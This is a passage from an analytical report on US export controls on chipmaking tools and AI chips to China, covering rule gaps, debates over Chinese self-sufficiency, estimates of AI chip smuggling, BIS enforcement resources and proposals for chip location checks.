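Other parts of the package made 7 nm production harder. Without EUV, SMIC relies on multipatterning, which uses several DUV exposures for each pattern, and each extra exposure requires more etching, coating and measuring. Allen's sources said SMIC had enough lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month across its two advanced factories but was short of American tools for these other steps. BIS sensibly restricted more of those tools. It also restricted machines that make the vertical connections through stacked memory chips, so that China couldn't easily produce its own high-bandwidth memory.

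Two new foreign direct product rules extended the controls to tools made outside the US, so an American toolmaker could no longer escape them by building its machines in Malaysia. The rules can cover any chipmaking machine that contains even one chip made with American equipment, which in practice is nearly every such machine in the world. One rule keeps the most advanced tools from all of China, and the other keeps a much longer list of tools from particular Chinese factories and companies.

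Allied countries can avoid the new rules by imposing equivalent controls. A Japanese or Dutch company exporting from home follows its own government's rules, but falls under the American rules if it ships from a country without such controls. BIS listed 33 exempt countries and left out South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. Officials told Allen they hoped the omission would push South Korea to join the arrangement between the US, Japan and the Netherlands. He thought South Korea might prefer to be bound by the American rule, since China would then have less reason to retaliate.

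The package also made it harder for sellers to plead ignorance. BIS published eight new red flags that exporters must check for, such as a factory for ordinary chips ordering equipment designed for advanced ones. It added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. Allen welcomed the red flags but complained that they had taken two years.

### The gaps and the delay

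Allen's main objections concerned memory. BIS left CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary computer memory, off the Entity List, although CXMT was open about its plans to make HBM2 and had been buying the equipment since early 2024. Lacking access to EUV hurts a memory maker less than a processor maker, and even Micron didn't plan to use EUV until 2025. Allen blamed the omission on toolmakers wanting orders from CXMT, which had nearly tripled its capacity in two years. According to an unconfirmed DigiTimes report that he cites, Japan also lobbied hard to keep CXMT off the list.

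BIS added XMC, which Allen describes as Huawei's main partner for high-bandwidth memory, to the Entity List, but gave it a licence exception for many general-purpose tools. XMC could buy machines for ordinary chips and later use them for advanced memory. Allen conceded that this was stricter than before, when XMC wasn't on the list. He worried more about the precedent, since every new Chinese factory could ask for the same treatment until someone proved it was making advanced chips.

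Allen also criticised BIS's advisory opinions, which are letters telling a company how the rules apply to it. For instance, an opinion can establish that a Chinese factory doesn't make advanced chips, so American suppliers can sell to it. BIS usually writes these letters without the State, Defense and Energy departments, and rarely publishes them. Industry sources told Allen that the opinions had greatly expanded legal sales of equipment to China.

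Allen's broadest complaint was that the US moved too slowly. It updated its controls about once a year, and the plans leaked. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that memory controls were likely, Chinese companies were stockpiling by early August, and the rule came out in December. By then Huawei had bought enough high-bandwidth memory for at least a year's production, mostly from Samsung. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US should make better use of chip export control authorities* (2025), Allen told a House panel in April 2025 that officials kept debating whether to launch a surprise attack or no attack, and compromised on "attack without the surprise".

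The argument is more worrying for machines than for memory. Huawei uses up its memory as it builds chips, so a year's stock lasts about a year, whereas an etching tool can run for many years if its owner can get parts. In 2023 Allen wrote that only simultaneous, unannounced restrictions by the US, Japan and the Netherlands had a clear path to shutting down SMIC's advanced factories. But three governments can't agree on such a plan without long negotiations, during which it could easily leak. The US could move faster alone, but before December 2024 that would have left Dutch and Japanese companies free to take the business.

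### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

In December 2024 Allen argued that missing some of their aims did not make the controls a failure, and that SMIC's struggles at 7 nm showed their effect. Other researchers think the controls have made matters worse. *Backfire*, an October 2025 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, concludes that they made Huawei more innovative and cost American companies at least $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024. Huawei replaced Android with its own operating system and raised its research spending to an average of 20 percent of revenue.

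ITIF's evidence partly undercuts this conclusion. ITIF reports that Huawei had been preparing for American restrictions since 2012 and more than tripled its research spending between 2013 and 2020. If Huawei was going to replace its American suppliers anyway, the controls caused less of the innovation, and fewer of the lost sales, than ITIF says. Huawei's share of the world market for phone processors also fell from 16 percent in 2020 to zero in 2022, and was only 4 percent in early 2025. ITIF is more persuasive when it argues that the US acted too late and should apply controls jointly with allies or not at all, and Allen would agree with much of that.

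CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, makes a better case. Beijing had spent decades pressing Chinese companies that use chips to buy Chinese ones, with disappointing results because foreign chips were generally better. The controls gave those companies their own reason to switch, since they might lose access to high-end foreign chips. Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment gained too. By CSIS's account, they had 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, and their share rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025. The paper adds that these gains were probably in equipment for older chips.

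The timing is less clear than they suggest. Allen's 2023 study cites an estimate by Doug Fuller of Copenhagen Business School that the Chinese share rose from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022. By those figures, the fastest growth came almost entirely before the October 2022 rules, though after the US had listed Huawei and SMIC.

In Senate testimony in December 2025, Allen responded to the argument that export controls push China towards self-sufficiency. He said China came to dominate solar cells without any American export controls on the equipment, and its electric-car industry grew with Tesla's help. The memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working to remove American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant controls applied to it. That example also supports his critics, because YMTC acted out of fear after the US cut off the Chinese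 telecoms company ZTE in 2018. Allen accepted that the controls had made China want self-sufficiency more, but said that wanting it was not enough to achieve it. He asked senators to stop trying to change Beijing's goals and instead make reaching them "as expensive and complicated as possible", but didn't list specific measures.

### SMIC and Chinese memory in late 2026

SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 percent coming from China, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, an article in the state-run Global Times. A quarter earlier, its factories were running at 93.7 percent of capacity and it was raising prices, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. These figures support the argument that the controls gave Chinese suppliers a captive market, but they are weak evidence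 about advanced chips because the revenue covers everything SMIC makes.

SMIC has improved its 7 nm process but has not clearly moved beyond it. Li and Yang (2026), in *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap*, report that the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max is made on SMIC's third 7 nm-class process and that some of its wiring is packed more tightly than in Intel's newest chips. But Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, found that the chip remains much less efficient than foreign rivals. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, counted 15 Chinese chip companies competing for SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity in July. That shortage is good evidence for Allen's view that the equipment controls still hurt.

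CXMT has moved beyond the HBM2 that worried Allen in 2024. It has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a type far above the American limit, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the company was preparing to start regular production even though only 20 to 30 percent of the output worked. Allen was right to see CXMT as a gap in the rules. Its willingness to produce at such low yields also shows how badly China needs the memory that the rules cut off.

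SMIC and CXMT both need more and better machines, and allied controls on those machines still have gaps. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reports that a witness at a November 2025 House hearing complained that the US had failed to block "the machines that make the machines". In July 2025, the White House had promised to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, including key subsystems, and to press allies to match them. David Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that it had not yet done so.

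## How do banned chips reach China, and can the Bureau of Industry and Security stop them?

Before October 2023, smugglers had little reason to move AI chips into China in bulk, because Chinese companies could lawfully buy the A800 and H800. By early 2024, large operations were smuggling the banned H100, according to industry sources in Allen's March 2025 report for CSIS. Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, getting them out of the port, and sending them through a third country to China. Harithas identified 11 tactics that smugglers could use, and thought smuggling was probably more common than people suspected because smugglers could combine several tactics at once.

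Harithas described how chips could be smuggled and did not count how many were, but journalists have found smugglers using similar tactics. Chinese sellers told reporters that they used shell companies abroad and relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. The Information found that smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines.

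Harithas proposed that the US certify chip distributors and require the use of approved shipping companies, which would tell BIS when a shipment failed to arrive. This would catch chips that disappear on the way, but not a front company that accepts delivery as planned and then sends the servers on to China, as prosecutors allege happened in the largest case so far.

### Eight networks and Singapore's invoices

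Allen's main evidence for the scale of smuggling came from The Information, which found at least eight smuggling networks in 2024 that had each handled transactions worth more than $100 million, or at least $800 million in total. One broker's order, for servers containing 2,400 H100s, was worth $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, the eight networks would have moved at least 16,000 chips.

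In his December 2024 CSIS report, Allen also wrote that Nvidia's revenue from Singapore rose from under $1 billion in the last three months of 2022 to close to $8 billion in the third quarter of 2024. He doubted that Singapore had enough spare electricity to run all those chips and suggested that the increase could be a sign of smuggling.

This is weak evidence, because Nvidia was reporting where it sent the invoice. Three months later, Allen himself reported that customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year to January 2025, but products shipped there accounted for only 2 percent. At least eight-ninths of what Nvidia billed there therefore went elsewhere and needed no electricity in Singapore. Nvidia's worldwide revenue also grew nearly sixfold over the two years in question.

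The shipping figures don't rule out diversion by buyers in Singapore, though. A front company can receive its invoice in Singapore and its servers in Malaysia, and in early 2025 Singapore charged three people with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers. Nvidia's later revenue figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year the company began reporting revenue by the location of its direct customers' headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

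### Does the seller have a reason to care?

Allen's argument about incentives is stronger. In every smuggling method reporters had described, the chip company sold the chips at full price before the smuggling began. Only the risk of a government fine gave it a financial reason to look closely at its customers. The largest administrative penalty BIS had then imposed was $300 million, while the Chinese market for AI chips was worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

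That comparison understates how large the fines could be. A company decides whether to trust one customer at a time, and US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the sale. CNAS calculated that several of the 2024 cases could each have brought a penalty of more than $200 million. But it also found that smuggling American technology to China had rarely led to penalties. If one bad sale in ten led to the maximum fine, the expected fine would be a fifth of the sale price, which the very high profit margins on these chips could cover.

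Allen's argument also fits poorly with his point that Nvidia can sell every chip it gets. If an honest customer is waiting for each chip, Nvidia gains little by selling to a smuggler. Industry and government officials told Allen that Nvidia had taken steps against smuggling. The incentive to ignore smuggling is probably greater for the companies that build and resell servers, because they compete with one another for customers and for supplies of Nvidia's chips.

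### How many chips got through?

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers modelled two smuggling routes. In one, small shell companies buy modest batches from resellers, and in the other, larger operations set up real cloud companies abroad, buy servers in volume and send some of them to China. The researchers ran the model many times with different guesses for unknowns such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS warned that the sellers' figures were patchy and probably unreliable.

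Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025. By then smugglers were also moving Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips, so Epoch measured the total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch estimated the flow in two ways. First, it listed alleged diversions outside China, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up the result to account for undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China by the volume each one handled.

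| Smuggled by the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversions | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resales | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The last row is a projection by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology. Epoch's combined median would be about a third of the AI computing power in China.

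The diversion estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that about a quarter of it had been detected, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud give similar rates, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught as often as tax evaders. The combined range is probably too narrow, because averaging two estimates cancels out some of their errors only if the errors are unrelated, and five of the cases appear in both of Epoch's lists. Epoch and ChinaTalk also both borrowed from CNAS's model, so the agreement with earlier work isn't independent confirmation.

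Even so, the estimates make a judgement Allen made in December 2024 look dated. He wrote that no reporting suggested smuggling near the scale China would need to keep up with the next generation of AI data centres. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power is roughly what Elon Musk's xAI had at the end of 2025. However, xAI can use much of its computing power for one model, while the smuggled chips are spread among many buyers.

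Resale prices suggest that the controls make servers more expensive for Chinese buyers, but that a well-funded lab could still afford them. In two cases for which Epoch gives both figures, servers that cost $50 million resold for $103 million, a markup of 106 percent, and servers that cost $180 million resold for $230 million, a markup of 28 percent.

### Two big allegations and a guilty plea

The diversions on Epoch's list add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that, and no court has ruled on either.

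The larger case involves Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, including the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the servers went through a sham company in Southeast Asia. According to Fortune (2026), Liaw has pleaded not guilty, prosecutors did not name Super Micro or its other executives in the case, and the company was conducting an internal investigation.

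The $2.5 billion is the value of what the sham company bought. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers shipped in April and May 2025 to China. Prosecutors also say the company had nowhere to use or store so many servers and that most of those it ordered for the defendants went to China. Epoch therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in purchases reached China.

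The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, but that Nvidia's inspections found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips could be in China, but the shortfall alone doesn't show where they went. In September C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped the ownership behind a "$4.6B chip importer already under U.S. scrutiny", a description that fits Megaspeed.

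Epoch's report mentions only one guilty plea, in the case of a company called Hao Global. It covers 1,776 H100s that are thought to have reached China, less than 1 percent of the alleged total. That share may grow, because prosecutors need time to build cases. They announced the Super Micro charges about ten months after the shipments they traced. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes a second, unrelated case in March 2026, also an allegation, that involved $170 million.

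C4ADS also found much smaller purchases by reading procurement contracts in public records. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, for about $1.7 million in total, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Buyers often hid the chips in large orders for many products, and used their academic status to justify imports while obscuring ties to the military or intelligence services. C4ADS calls universities a key channel. Fifty-six chips is a tiny number compared with Epoch's estimates, but a handful can matter to a military laboratory.

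### The case for a bigger BIS

BIS can spot a large scheme, since it put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the alleged front company long before prosecutors announced the charges. But in CSIS's 2022 report *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, Allen, Benson and Reinsch argued that BIS lacked the staff and tools to do this often. They interviewed more than 50 people, including officials, executives and technology experts, and learned that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. The main government database of trade records was so unreliable that running the same search twice could return different results. The Commerce Department's own data covered only direct exports from the US, so it missed goods that a buyer sent on from a third country.

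Once BIS suspected a shell company, it needed weeks or months to gather the evidence to put that company on the Entity List, and the buyers could sometimes set up a replacement in days. BIS also processed 41,446 licence applications in fiscal 2021, 9.4 percent more than the year before, and expected the October 2022 rules to add at least 1,600 a year.

The Biden administration asked Congress to raise the BIS budget by $66 million for fiscal 2023. Of this, $36 million was for a new programme to police imports of foreign technology, such as Huawei's telecoms equipment, and $23 million made up for inflation since 2020. That left $7 million for real growth in export control work. The $23 million would have helped only by restoring what the agency could afford before the Russia and China rules added to its work.

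The three authors asked for a further $44.6 million a year:

- $25 million, for five years, for data, software, training and specialist analysts
- $18.4 million for 48 more enforcement posts
- $1.2 million for secure offices where the new staff could handle classified material.

The CSIS study predicted that modern software would make analysts five to ten times as productive. It could show, for example, that a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe shared a phone number with a supplier of engines to the Russian military. The example is plausible, but the study had not tested the productivity figure at BIS. It based its $25 million cost estimate partly on conversations with technology providers, and one of its two funders was Accrete AI, which sells AI software to government agencies. Better software was probably worth buying, but these are poor sources for its price and benefits.

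The findings better support the request for enforcement agents. Even with bad tools, BIS's analysts were already finding more suspicious companies than the agents could inspect, so faster analysis alone would have added to the backlog. Forty-eight new posts might not have reduced it much, since one interviewee thought that even 500 criminal investigators in the US would have more than enough work.

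Two years later, Allen repeated the complaint in CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, writing that BIS had fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million to oversee trillions of dollars of trade. He also wanted more help from the intelligence agencies, which had been deeply involved in export enforcement during the Cold War. CNAS put BIS's 2025 budget at $191 million. By its estimate, smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made $140 million in profit, while BIS spent about $55 million a year enforcing export controls. CNAS urged Congress to grant the White House's request for $313 million in fiscal 2026, a 64 percent increase.

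### What money would not fix

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. Without one, the agency could struggle to turn a sudden budget increase into trained investigators. A 2024 Senate inquiry faulted both BIS's funding and its use of the powers it already had.

Some critics think the main problem is what BIS approves. In fiscal 2021 it approved 86 percent of licence applications, returned 12.3 percent without a decision and refused 1.7 percent. The low refusal rate doesn't show that BIS was careless, because the figures cover all products and destinations and companies seldom apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse. The critics have better evidence in the licences worth billions of dollars that BIS granted to suppliers of Huawei and SMIC. BIS knew who the buyers were when it approved those sales,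 so hiring more investigators would not have stopped them.

Chinese companies may get some of the chips without breaking any rules. In September 2026 Asia Times described an investigation into the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. The subsidiary had freely exported Nvidia's most advanced chips because of a loophole in the Entity List rules. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified at least two more Nvidia customers in the US with Chinese owners. Ownership alone doesn't show that their chips went to China, but it could give Chinese companies access to them. BIS can close such gaps by rewriting a rule, which takes far fewer resources than tracking shipments around Southeast Asia.

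In *From Reaction to Strategy*, Harithas warned that an agency as small as BIS would fail if it tried to chase each new form of evasion. He wanted the US to set clearer objectives and persuade allies to share the work. Allies could help with inspections, since American agents can't search a warehouse in Malaysia or Singapore without the local government's consent.

### Making the chips report where they are

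CNAS proposed two ways to get more information without hiring many more investigators. Congress could pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for securities fraud. In April 2025, a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to do this. Chip companies could also add software that lets a chip's owner prove the chip isn't in China.

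One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have signed. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that passes this test with a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the cause may only be a bad connection, but inspectors could check the slow chips first. Copied serial numbers wouldn't defeat this check, as long as smugglers couldn't extract the secret key that the chip uses to sign its answers.

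The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. Kozlowskyj wrote that Congress approved it on 26 March 2026, but that can't have been final passage, because WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment published a month later, describes the bill as still moving through Congress. In early December Congress was also considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill.

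Location checks would make it harder to repeat the scheme alleged in the Super Micro case, since servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia and then diverted to China would soon stop responding from the region. The checks would do little about chips already in China unless the owners installed the new software, which the owners have no reason to do. A chip in Malaysia would also pass the check even if everyone using it remotely was in Beijing.
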